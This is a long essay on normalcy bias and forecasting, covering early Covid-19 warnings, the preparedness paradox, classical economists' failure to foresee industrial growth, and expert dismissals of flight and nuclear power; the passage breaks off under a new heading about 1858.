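On 6 February 2020 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but that the possibility was still open and it was too soon to tell people not to worry. She then published an article advising readers to buy essential supplies, which was the right advice even though her prediction was wrong.

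A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent. If spending £20 on shopping early would spare a household £1,000 of trouble, it is worth doing at any probability above 2%. Closing schools costs far more and needs a higher probability, though Alexander thinks 10 or 20% would have justified quarantine and social distancing. Harford's account fits this explanation, since he accepted a terrifying forecast and still did nothing.

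The obvious weakness of the list of early preparers is that Alexander drew it up in April 2020, when everyone knew who had been right. Some of them may sound alarms often. In 2014 Tufekci warned about Ebola in much the same terms, citing an official US prediction that there could be a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that the epidemic might become enormous and that people should prepare for it. That is fair if preparing takes little money or effort, but someone deciding whether to believe the next warning still needs to know how often such warnings come true.

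### Why expecting little had a good record

Before 2020, people who expected each new outbreak to fade were usually right. In 1976 the US government launched a mass vaccination campaign against a swine flu that never spread widely. In 2009 the British health minister Andy Burnham warned that the country could have more than 100,000 cases of swine flu a day. spiked's *An epidemic of doomsday forecasts* (2020) includes his forecast in a long list of scares. The 2009 flu did become a pandemic and killed tens of thousands of people, but it did not bring ordinary life to a halt.

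Harford counts five near misses in the years before Covid-19: SARS, two dangerous influenza strains, Ebola and MERS. Someone who predicted each time that life would carry on would have been right. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next outbreak will be a disaster by adding one to the number of past disasters, adding two to the number of outbreaks, and dividing the first by the second. With no disasters in five outbreaks, the chance is one in seven, or about 14%. The rule is crude, and counting the many outbreaks that caused no alarm would lower the figure considerably. But being right about five outbreaks is weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

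People without symptoms spread SARS little or not at all, as a leader of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, explains in an exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Isolating the sick was therefore enough to stop it. People without symptoms could spread the new virus, so the containment of SARS was a poor guide to whether the same methods would work again.

Gardner observes in *Why were we not prepared* that people tend to treat a 1% chance as no chance at all, and that this usually saves them money. Someone who predicts every year that a disaster with an annual probability of 1% won't happen will be right in about 99 years out of 100, but the chance of at least one such disaster over a century is 63%. Counting correct predictions makes this forecaster look excellent, because a missed disaster counts no more than one uneventful year.

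### The preparedness paradox

Some warnings that seem like false alarms may have been correct. In the preparedness paradox, people take a warning seriously and prevent most of the harm, and observers then conclude that the warning was exaggerated. The usual example is the Year 2000 problem. Programmers repaired software that could not handle dates after 1999, few systems failed, and some commentators later called the effort an overreaction. Alexander suggests that warnings like Tufekci's may similarly have helped contain Ebola in 2014.

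The paradox affects any attempt to count false alarms. Suppose that no disaster follows ten alarms, in three cases because precautions prevented it. Only seven were false alarms, but someone who looks only at outcomes will count ten and trust the next warning too little.

Normalcy bias also makes precautions hard to maintain. In 2006 California announced a stockpile that included 50 million respirator masks, but after a recession the next governor cut the funding. Canada's preparedness programmes eroded after SARS, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, while South Korea, which had fought MERS more recently, stayed more vigilant.

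But anyone whose prediction of disaster has failed can appeal to the paradox and claim that the warning prevented the harm. Testing this claim requires comparing places or periods with and without the precautions. Hallett's report gives a small example from the autumn of 2020, when Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week before bringing them back, which coincided with a 25% increase in cases. One week in one place can't show how much the restrictions achieved, but it is better evidence than the number of people who didn't fall ill.

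## The Industrial Revolution as British economists saw it

Many people who misjudged Covid-19 in February 2020 knew it by April. But the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1830, was so slow that some of the best-informed people in Britain lived through it without learning what it would lead to. Adam Smith (*The Wealth of Nations*, 1776), Thomas Malthus (his essay on population, 1798) and David Ricardo (*Principles*, 1817) all thought that economic growth would eventually have to stop. John Stuart Mill still thought so in 1848, when Britain had the highest output per head of any country.

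### Why growth had to stop

Smith believed there was a limit to how rich a country could become. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, notes that Smith twice wrote of a country that had acquired its "full complement of riches". Such a country had grown as rich as its soil, climate and situation allowed, and both wages and profits there would probably be very low. Smith's evidence was the rate of interest, which he expected to fall as a country ran out of profitable investments. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime, and private people with good credit at 3.5% to 4.5%. In Holland, which Smith considered richer for its size, the corresponding rates were 2% and 3%. He concluded that Holland "seems to be approaching near this state", with England some way behind.

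Adam Smith sometimes sounded more optimistic. Macfarlane (2000), in *The Riddle of the Modern World*, quotes his early remark that a state needs little besides "peace, easy taxes, and a tolerable administration of justice" to reach the highest degree of opulence. Even there, Smith wrote as if opulence had an upper limit.

Malthus argued that "population, when unchecked, increases in a geometrical ratio," while the food supply could at best increase arithmetically. If a population doubles every generation and farmers add an amount equal to the original food supply each time, then after four generations there are sixteen times as many people and five times as much food. Malthus understood compounding better than the people who guessed at Covid cases in 2020, but he wrongly assumed that food production could grow only linearly.

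Ricardo argued that growth would end because a rising population would force farmers onto poorer land. Suppose that ten labourers grow 100 sacks of grain a year on the best land, 80 on middling land and 60 on poor land, and that they need 50 sacks to live on. While good land is plentiful, their employer keeps 50 sacks as profit. As the population grows, farmers have to cultivate the middling land, where the profit is 30 sacks, and then the poor land, where it is 10. Farmers on the best land end up no better off, because others bid for their fields until the landlord collects the difference as rent. Ricardo thought that workers wouldn't gain for long either, because higher wages would encourage population growth and the extra workers would bring wages back down. Once profits are too low to be worth the risk, people stop investing and growth ends.

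Ricardo thought that the low return to labour and capital in what economists call the stationary state would be permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". The limit applied to factories too, since wool, cotton, leather and timber came from the land, as did the charcoal that ironmasters used to smelt ore.

The economists knew that inventions could postpone the end of growth. Mill wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy* that if countries had not reached the stationary state long ago, it was because "the goal itself flies before us". Smith had thought ordinary people would live poorly once growth stopped, whereas Mill thought the stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition", with less competition for money and some land left wild. Both forecast an end to growth, though Smith disliked the prospect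 and Mill welcomed it, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the forecast.

### What they made of machines

Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he withdrew his earlier view that labour-saving machines benefited everyone and argued, with an example, that they could harm workers.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages instead of £13,000. His capital and profit are unchanged, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.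 Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machines "is not founded on prejudice and error".

He then softened the conclusion, explaining that his example assumed the machine is invented suddenly and widely adopted, whereas in reality "these discoveries are gradual" and mostly affect how people invest new savings. He added that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, and that a country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad.

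Ricardo thought hard about whom machines would hurt, but he did not suggest in his chapter on machinery that they might remove the limit set by land. In his account, population growth makes food more expensive, which pushes up wages and leads employers to turn to machinery. The spread of machines was therefore a consequence of the shortage of land, and gave him no reason to expect the shortage to end.

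Mill doubted that the inventions made so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He thought they had allowed more people to live the same life of drudgery, and more manufacturers to make fortunes. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* dates this passage to both 1848 and 1871, so Mill apparently let it stand for more than twenty years. His description of the past was less strange than it sounds today, since Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that real wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which they blame on rapid population growth. Mill also wrote that inventions had "not yet begun to effect those great changes in human destiny" of which they were capable. He expected these changes to come eventually, but only if people also limited their numbers and made their institutions fairer.

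### How coal undid the argument

Wrigley restates Ricardo's limit in terms of energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which fed workers and draught animals and supplied firewood for heat. Plants capture less than half of one per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, and a hectare of woodland can't also grow wheat. Such an economy could make its land more productive, but each improvement was harder than the last. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley uses the economist William Stanley Jevons's phrase "laborious poverty" for the condition that coal allowed people to escape.

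Coal is also the remains of plants, but they grew about 300 million years ago, so it takes up no fields. Burning it let people use a stock of energy instead of relying on each year's plant growth. Wrigley cites a rule of thumb that a ton of coal a year replaces about one hectare of woodland. In the early nineteenth century Britain was mining more than 20 million tons a year. Replacing that coal with firewood would have taken more than 20 million hectares of woodland, and England, Scotland and Wales together cover about 23 million.

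Coal at first replaced only firewood, because it gave heat and not motion. Steam engines turned the heat into movement, and coal could then do the work of horses and people as well. On the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley gives estimates of energy use in England and Wales, in thousands of terajoules a year:

| Period | Firewood | Coal | All sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 21 | 7 | 65 | 11% |
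| 1700–09 | 22 | 84 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 23 | 141 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 19 | 409 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 2 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% |

These figures suggest that the economists misjudged their own time. When Smith described the limits that soil and climate place on a nation's wealth, the British already got most of their energy from coal. But he could not have calculated that share, because physicists did not establish until the 1840s that heat and mechanical work are interchangeable. Coal consumption per head also doubled roughly every half-century for three hundred years, so there was no obvious break to notice.

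Stern (2020) describes economists and historians as divided over whether coal was decisive, and lists a long line of researchers who think it was. Bouscasse and colleagues offer some support for that view, attributing much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land in production. They also find that, even before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down too weakly to keep them always at subsistence. If so, the mechanism that Malthus and Ricardo described was real but weaker than they claimed.

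### How little there was to see

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts revised the estimates in 1985, and Wrigley calculated that Crafts's figures imply a rise of only 29%. Crafts put annual growth in output per head at 0.01% from 1760 to 1780, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. These rates, which Wrigley quotes, compound to about 26%.

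A family with £30 a year whose income rose exactly in line with these averages would have gained less than a penny a year while Smith was writing his book. In the 1790s it would have gained about two shillings a year, and one bad harvest could have cost it far more. Over forty years at the 1790s rate, its income would have risen by 15%, slowly enough for people's idea of a normal income to rise with it.

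Better statistics would not have alerted Malthus either. Crafts estimates that output per head grew by 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760, almost the same as in the last two decades of the century. Later research has changed the details more than the general picture. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds no trend growth per person before the 1660s, and that growth then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) concludes that growth accelerated gradually, with no "take-off".

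Growth was slow partly because the new industries were small. Goldstone reports Crafts's finding that these industries, and steam power in particular, added little to overall growth before 1830. The economist Joel Mokyr illustrated why with a calculation that Wrigley repeats. If a modern sector makes up 10% of an economy and grows by 4% a year, while the rest grows by 1%, the whole economy grows by 1.3%. After twenty years its growth rate has risen only to about 1.5%. The modern sector takes 74 years to become as large as the traditional one, and even then the whole economy grows by only 2.5%.

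People who lived near the new industries saw much more change than the averages suggest. Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* quotes a historian of the West Midlands, where the coal-fired blast furnace arrived in 1766. Within a generation, furnaces lit up the night sky, smoke darkened the day, and people were calling the district the Black Country. Yascha Mounk may therefore be right that the revolution should have been obvious in early nineteenth-century Manchester, but most British people did not live in places like that.

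The national figures were unusual mainly because they did not get worse. By the early nineteenth century the English population was growing fast enough to double in just over forty years. In the past, growth that fast would have lowered living standards substantially, and Wrigley thinks the absence of a fall is persuasive evidence that something remarkable was happening. He argues that the revolution was more the absence of an expected slowdown than an acceleration. This could become clear only once the slowdown was overdue.

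### People who noticed

Some contemporaries were amazed all the same. The merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the progress of British manufactures in the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". A year later the mill owner and reformer Robert Owen credited mechanical inventions with a rapid increase in the country's wealth, population and political influence. Maneschi recounts that workers smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and that the essayist Thomas Carlyle called the period the "Age of Machinery".

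Charles Babbage, a mathematician who designed calculating engines, published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* in 1832. According to his preface to the second edition, the public bought 3,000 copies within two months, despite little advertising and some obstruction from booksellers. Babbage credited mainly the book's subject. The sales show that many readers were curious about workshops, but not that they expected workshops to end the scarcity of land.

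The term "industrial revolution" came later. Historians long attributed it to the Frenchman Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui, who used it in 1837, and the Belgian Natalis de Briavoinne, who used it in 1839, though Mokyr notes that others had used it earlier. Friedrich Engels, who observed conditions in Manchester in the 1840s, used it too. It became popular only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published in 1884, more than a century after Watt patented his improved steam engine.

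The best-known prediction came from the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay. In 1830 he reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who thought that England was heading for destruction and that its people had been better off before the Reformation. In the review, reprinted by Econlib, Macaulay imagined Britain in 1930 with fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day. Sussex would be richer than the richest parts of Yorkshire were in 1830, and every house would have machines built on principles not yet discovered. He wrote that if he prophesied all this, "many people would think us insane".

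Macaulay was right about living standards and household machines, and close on population, since about 49 million people lived in Britain and Ireland in 1930. He was wrong about gardens at the top of Ben Nevis. He also expected railways and steam to replace all other travel, and did not foresee the car. He hedged by writing "We prophesy nothing", and pointed out that Parliament in 1720 would not have believed an accurate description of 1830.

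Macaulay blamed the fact that, to almost everyone, the conditions they are used to seem "to be the necessary state of things". People know that life has improved up to their own time, he wrote, but never expect it to improve for the next generation. In the same passage he made the argument that people now make about chronocentrism. He admitted that he could not prove wrong those who said society had reached a turning point, but pointed out that everyone before them had said so too. He listed past alarms over the national debt, from the patriots of 1640, who thought a million a year would ruin the country, to the statesmen of 1783, who despaired at a debt of £240 million.

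Macaulay thought society had a natural tendency to improve and that England had been getting richer for centuries, so he expected it to keep getting richer. He was right to reject the pessimists' prediction of decline, but he did not see that an economy that kept growing while its population doubled was something new. His argument from past false alarms gave him no reason to notice this.

### Bias or sound reasoning?

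Kennedy (2005) argues in *What Industrial Revolution?* that Adam Smith showed no sign of being aware of the Industrial Revolution, and that his contemporaries probably weren't either. James Watt worked in Glasgow University's instrument workshop from 1756 to 1765, and Smith was a professor at the university for most of that time. But Watt did not patent his improved engine until 1769, so Smith could have seen Watt's skill as an instrument maker without seeing much of an industrial revolution.

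Mokyr calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware of the Industrial Revolution "simply and patently false". But Smith wrote at its very beginning, Malthus cared mostly about population and agriculture, and the new industries were concentrated in a few regions. *Is there a "Ricardian Vice"?* goes further in defending Ricardo, arguing that he was well informed about manufacturing and had begun to see its role in driving growth. Mokyr and Wrigley disagree less than this suggests, since both accept that the economists knew about the new machines, and Mokyr accepts that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress would last. He says, however, that the economists who expected it to be temporary based this largely on theory rather than evidence.

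But the Dutch experience supported the theory. In the 1670s about 40% of the Dutch workforce was in agriculture, a share England reached only around 1800. Dutch agriculture had become highly productive and Dutch towns had grown rapidly, but the economy stalled in the eighteenth century. Wrigley thinks Smith was right to see England following the same path, and that England would probably have stalled too without coal. He writes that the economists' forecasts, "though logical, proved unfounded".

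Bayes' rule helps show why a careful observer in 1790 could have agreed with Smith. Under one hypothesis, England was repeating the Dutch success and would stall; under the other, it was escaping the limits to growth altogether. Both predicted some decades of growing towns, productive farms and rising wealth, so observing these gave a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favoured either hypothesis. Even the use of a stored fuel had a precedent, because the Dutch had burned peat in their breweries and brick kilns. The steam engine had no precedent, but it still supplied little of the country's power.

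Macaulay's method of extrapolating the trend worked for England in 1830, but it would have done badly in the Netherlands. A Dutch writer in 1670 who saw a century of improvement and expected another would have been disappointed, and Smith's reasoning would have given the right answer. Four famous economists and one famous essayist are too few to show which method is better in general.

Normalcy bias therefore describes Smith, Malthus and Ricardo poorly. They did not play down the signs of change, and they predicted a future quite different from the growth around them. They assumed that this growth was the old kind, limited by land, and they had good reason to until evidence began to distinguish it from a new kind. The charge is stronger against Mill, who was still writing in 1848 that manufacturers drew all their materials from the land. By then England had grown well past the stage at which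 the Dutch had stalled, and coal was supplying most of the country's energy.

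## Flight and nuclear energy: experts who said it could not be done

Predictions about flight and nuclear energy are easier to check than those of Smith and Ricardo. One flight is enough to show that a machine can fly, while it took generations to find out whether land would always limit growth. Several eminent people were badly wrong about flight and nuclear energy. Some considered only the methods known at the time, others missed results that someone had already obtained, and a few underestimated their own work.

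### Arguing from the means then known

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected scientists in the United States, made the best-known case against flying machines. He published it in *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, and again in the weekly *Independent* in October 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers flew. He later reprinted the second article, with parts of the first, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

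Newcomb's main argument was about size. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold, because weight depends on volume, but its wing area rises only fourfold. Each square metre of wing then has to carry twice as much. A bigger engine doesn't make up the difference, because its power rises less than eightfold, and thinning the wings to save weight would make them too weak. Newcomb saw the same pattern in nature, where most fliers are insects and the condor, which weighs much less than a man, is said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would take a new force or a new metal, one so light and stiff that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick weighed no more than a ton and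 didn't bend.

Newcomb also objected that only speed keeps a flying machine up. He imagined its owner darting along at several hundred feet per second and asked, "How is he ever going to stop?" A steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives, but a flying machine would drop. He also argued from history that people had almost never solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors without first discovering something those predecessors had no idea of.

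The law about size is correct, and it means that a large machine is harder to get off the ground than a small one. But it doesn't show at what size flight becomes impossible, and Newcomb never calculated this. He knew that lift also depends on speed. A wing moving twice as fast at the same angle produces four times the lift, so a machine with doubled dimensions needs to fly only about 41% faster. After Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could in effect combine many small machines instead of enlarging one, Newcomb conceded that the law compares machines of the same design.

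The Wrights instead stretched cloth over two light wings, one above the other, and braced them with struts and wires. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture he gave in the same month as Newcomb's first article, Wilbur Wright credited the engineer Octave Chanute with adapting this kind of truss from bridges. The bracing made the wings stiff, so they did not need Newcomb's metal. The aeroplane that flew on 17 December 1903 had about 47 square metres of wing, while Newcomb's sheet would have covered 400. The aeroplane weighed 338 kilograms and had a 12-horsepower engine, according to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*.

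Engines had also improved without any new force. When Chanute introduced Wright's lecture, he recalled that the lightest steam engine fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate the Wrights' engine would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as their whole aeroplane. By 1901 petrol engines weighed 15 pounds per horsepower or less, which would make the Wrights' engine at most 180 pounds.

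Landing also turned out to be easy. On its longest flight that day, the aeroplane covered about 260 metres in 59 seconds against a wind of about ten metres per second. It moved through the air at about 47 feet per second, not several hundred, and over the ground at about a runner's pace.

The other famous dismissal is *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial printed in the *New York Times* on 9 October 1903. Two days earlier, a machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River straight after launch. The editorial supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It reasoned that because machines can't try to fly as birds do, mathematicians and mechanics might need a thousand times as long, or "from one million to ten million years". The Wrights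 flew 69 days after it appeared. People usually quote the figure as a forecast, though the writer was plainly joking. The serious point was that Langley's calculations were probably right, but no workshop could build a machine that matched them closely enough. Some journalists were kinder, and *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* regretted the newspapers' treatment of him.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, had much better grounds for dismissing nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his Cambridge laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for particles), far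 more than the proton brought in. But nuclei are tiny, and they repel protons because both have a positive charge, so almost every proton missed. If, in round figures, each proton carried half a million electronvolts and one in a hundred million split a nucleus, the experimenters would have put in about three million times as much energy as they got out.

That gap was too large for better equipment to close, and no power station today works by firing protons at lithium. Rutherford mistakenly extended the conclusion to every way of transforming atoms. James Chadwick, another of his Cambridge colleagues, had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

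The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. That autumn he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep itself going. One neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after eighty doublings there would be more than a million billion billion, enough to split every nucleus in about half a kilogram of uranium.

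But Szilard didn't know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and wrongly suspected beryllium. For five years neither he nor anyone else found a suitable element, so physicists who agreed with Rutherford had little reason to reconsider. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium they had bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split, a process they named fission.

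### Ignoring results already obtained

Parts of Newcomb's argument were out of date when he made it. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley* recounts that one of Langley's engine-driven models, which weighed far more than a watch, flew successfully in May 1896. Newcomb himself described an experiment in which the inventor Hiram Maxim's machine rose from its track, yet he treated Maxim's decision to give up as evidence that flight was impossible. The machine weighed 8,000 pounds, and Wright told his audience that it had failed only because nobody could balance and steer it.

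Newcomb was wrong that every breakdown in the air had to be fatal. A flying machine could glide after its engine stopped, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides with no engine at all. Accidents could still be fatal, as Newcomb said, and Lilienthal eventually died in a fall.

Newcomb kept his doubts after the Wrights had flown. According to *The Limits of Flight* (1908), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, he was still not persuaded in September 1908 that aviation had made great practical progress, although the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing three years before. His arguments in 1901 were easier to excuse, because nobody had yet flown.

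The editors of *Scientific American* also doubted flights that had already taken place. In January 1906, in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, they discussed a letter in a Paris motoring paper that listed the Wrights' flights near Dayton, Ohio, the previous autumn. They asked why no American reporter had found out about the flights if they were real. The form of this argument is sound, because if reporters would almost certainly have written about real flights, their silence is strong evidence that there weren't any.

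Reporters didn't write about the Wright brothers' flights even when they heard of them. Fred Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* describes how the brothers invited the local press to a trial in 1904. Twelve or fifteen reporters came, but the engine misfired and the aeroplane rose only a few feet before coming down. One or two returned the next day, when the engine failed again, and no reporters came after that. Later, passengers who had seen the aeroplane from a passing electric railway car asked the *Dayton Daily News* why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its city editor admitted to Kelly, who had ignored the story himself as a young reporter nearby. The press was silent because editors thought flight was impossible, and *Scientific American* then counted that silence as evidence against flight, though it came from the same disbelief.

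The magazine also had better reasons for doubt. The Wrights had not yet obtained their patents, so they released no photographs and refused to fly in public. When the brothers named seventeen witnesses, the editors sent them questions and got eleven replies. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (7 April 1906) treated the flights as real, twelve weeks after the magazine had called them fabled. The editors could have checked sooner. In December 1905 an Ohio businessman named Henry Weaver had gone to Dayton on behalf of a relative in the French Aero Club. He spoke to a banker's family and a farmer who had watched the flights, and was convinced before he left town.

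In October 1905, the month of the Wrights' 24-mile flight, the United States War Department told them that it would not consider a flying machine until somebody had brought one to the stage of practical operation. Kelly explains that the department had received many proposals for flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and answered them with form letters. That was a reasonable response to almost all of them.

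### Discounting one's own work

In August 1901 the Wrights left their camp in North Carolina disappointed, because their new glider lifted much less than they had calculated. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's recollection that he predicted people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. Wilbur gave the figure as fifty years in a 1908 speech in Paris, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*.

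All three versions date from after the brothers had succeeded, when the gloomy prediction made a good story. Wilbur sounded more hopeful at the time. In his lecture that September, he told the engineers that wings and engines were already good enough and that only balance and steering remained. Once someone worked those out, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He gave no date, so he may have expected that to take decades, but he clearly didn't think the problem was hopeless.

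Octave Chanute, who had been at the camp, assured the Wright brothers that they had done better than anyone before them, but Wilbur was comparing the glider with what he had hoped for and how far they still had to go. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers were almost ready to give up, and Chanute's invitation to lecture saved the project because Wilbur had to review all their work.

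In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome unknowingly split uranium by bombarding it with neutrons. Fermi took the new radioactive substances this produced to be elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously. Fermi received the Nobel Prize on 10 December 1938, partly for these supposed new elements. Within two weeks Hahn and Strassmann had submitted the paper that overturned this interpretation.

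By Szilard's later account, Fermi said in early 1939 that there was a remote possibility that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. In December 1942 Fermi led the team that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago.

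This does not prove that ten per cent was too low, since nobody yet knew how many neutrons a splitting nucleus released. Fermi and Szilard disagreed mainly about what to do. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought it prudent to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it prudent to assume that it was real and take precautions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses Wilbur Wright and Fermi as examples of insiders who did not foresee their own success.

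### What the lists leave out

Lists of failed predictions often feature these cases. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes both the *New York Times* editorial and Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away. Like other such lists, it leaves out the experts who were right to doubt.

Newcomb was one of these experts. In his essays about flight, he also ridiculed a Congress-funded attempt to make rain over Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. He rejected a scheme for a balloon that would float because it had no air in it, arguing that no known material could be thin enough and still withstand the outside pressure. He reminded readers that mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle.

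The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, and no one has built a working one since. In 1903, the year of the Wrights' first flight, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays, and dozens of other scientists reported seeing its effects. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904, he secretly removed a prism essential to the experiment, and Blondlot still reported the same results. In 1989 two chemists in Utah claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and most physicists dismissed the claim within months, after other laboratories failed to reproduce it.

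The lists also leave out people who expected too much of flight and nuclear energy, who are as easy to find as those who expected too little. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recalled high hopes between 1885 and 1900 that the age of flying was at hand. Maxim then gave up after spending $100,000, a machine funded by the French government failed, and Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher died in crashes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter".

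People can easily cite Newcomb's mistake about flight to defend a discredited idea. *Historical Perspective*, which retells the mistake, appears on a website named after Johann Bessler's wheel, an eighteenth-century device that supposedly turned for ever. But experts' dismissal of a working aeroplane is no reason to believe in the wheel.

### What a dismissal is worth

Whether a dismissal should change anyone's mind depends on how often the same experts dismiss true claims. In the invented numbers below, inventors announce 1,000 breakthroughs, of which 20 are real. One group of experts rejects almost every claim, and the other tries to tell real breakthroughs from false ones.

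| Invented example: 1,000 claims, 20 of them real | Reject almost everything | Try to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Real breakthroughs dismissed | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| False claims dismissed | 960 of 980 | 931 of 980 |
| Chance that a claim is real, before any verdict | 2% | 2% |
| Chance after a dismissal | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Chance after an endorsement | 4.8% | 24.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 961 | 947 |

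When the first group dismisses a claim, the chance that it is real falls only from 2% to 1.9%. These experts are right in 98% of their dismissals, but only because 98% of all claims are false. When the second group dismisses a claim, the chance falls from 2% to about 0.4%. The first group still gives more correct verdicts overall, so counting correct verdicts would favour the less informative experts.

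Expert dismissal is not evidence for a claim in either column. If experts reject every claim, their rejection is not evidence either way, so the probability that a claim is true stays at the base rate, here 2%. The same applies to people who are always announcing turning points.

Nobody knows which column real experts resemble. The answer probably varies between fields, and we can't learn it from famous mistakes. The War Department's form letters clearly belong in the left column, because a clerk who sends everyone the same reply gives no information about any particular machine.

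Newcomb at least gave reasons that a reader could have examined. A proof ruled out squaring the circle, and the strength of known materials ruled out the airless balloon. His case against the aeroplane rested on a law showing that larger machines are at a disadvantage, but he had no figure for the size at which they stop flying. A reader of McClure's could have asked him for one without knowing any aeronautics. Rutherford did have figures, and they ruled out getting power by firing protons at nuclei, but they did not apply to neutrons.

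## Two million diplomatic cables: can contemporaries tell what will matter?

Whether an event is historic depends on what happens later, unlike whether a machine can fly, which Newcomb could in principle have got right in 1901. The philosopher Arthur Danto based an argument on this in the 1960s. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler would record that rebels in Prague had thrown officials out of a window, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew yet how long the war would last. Nor could the Chronicler single out Isaac Newton's birth as important when it happened.

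Historians constantly describe events by referring to later ones, so Danto concluded that even a perfect record made at the time would be inadequate as history. Contemporaries therefore can't be certain what will matter, though they may still guess well. Someone keeping such a record in 1618, knowing the armies and alliances, might have thought a long war likely.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, accepts Danto's examples but argues that they have little practical importance and are not special to history. Biologists, for instance, can't tell whether a group of animals that has split off will become a new species until many generations later. The paper also separates two reasons why people miss an event's significance. Sometimes the future is still open, so even someone who knew all the present facts and had the right concepts couldn't tell. At other times the evidence is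 already there, but people lack the concept they need to recognise it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils, and neither noticed the scratches and boulders that a glacier had left all around them.

### The uneventful year 1858

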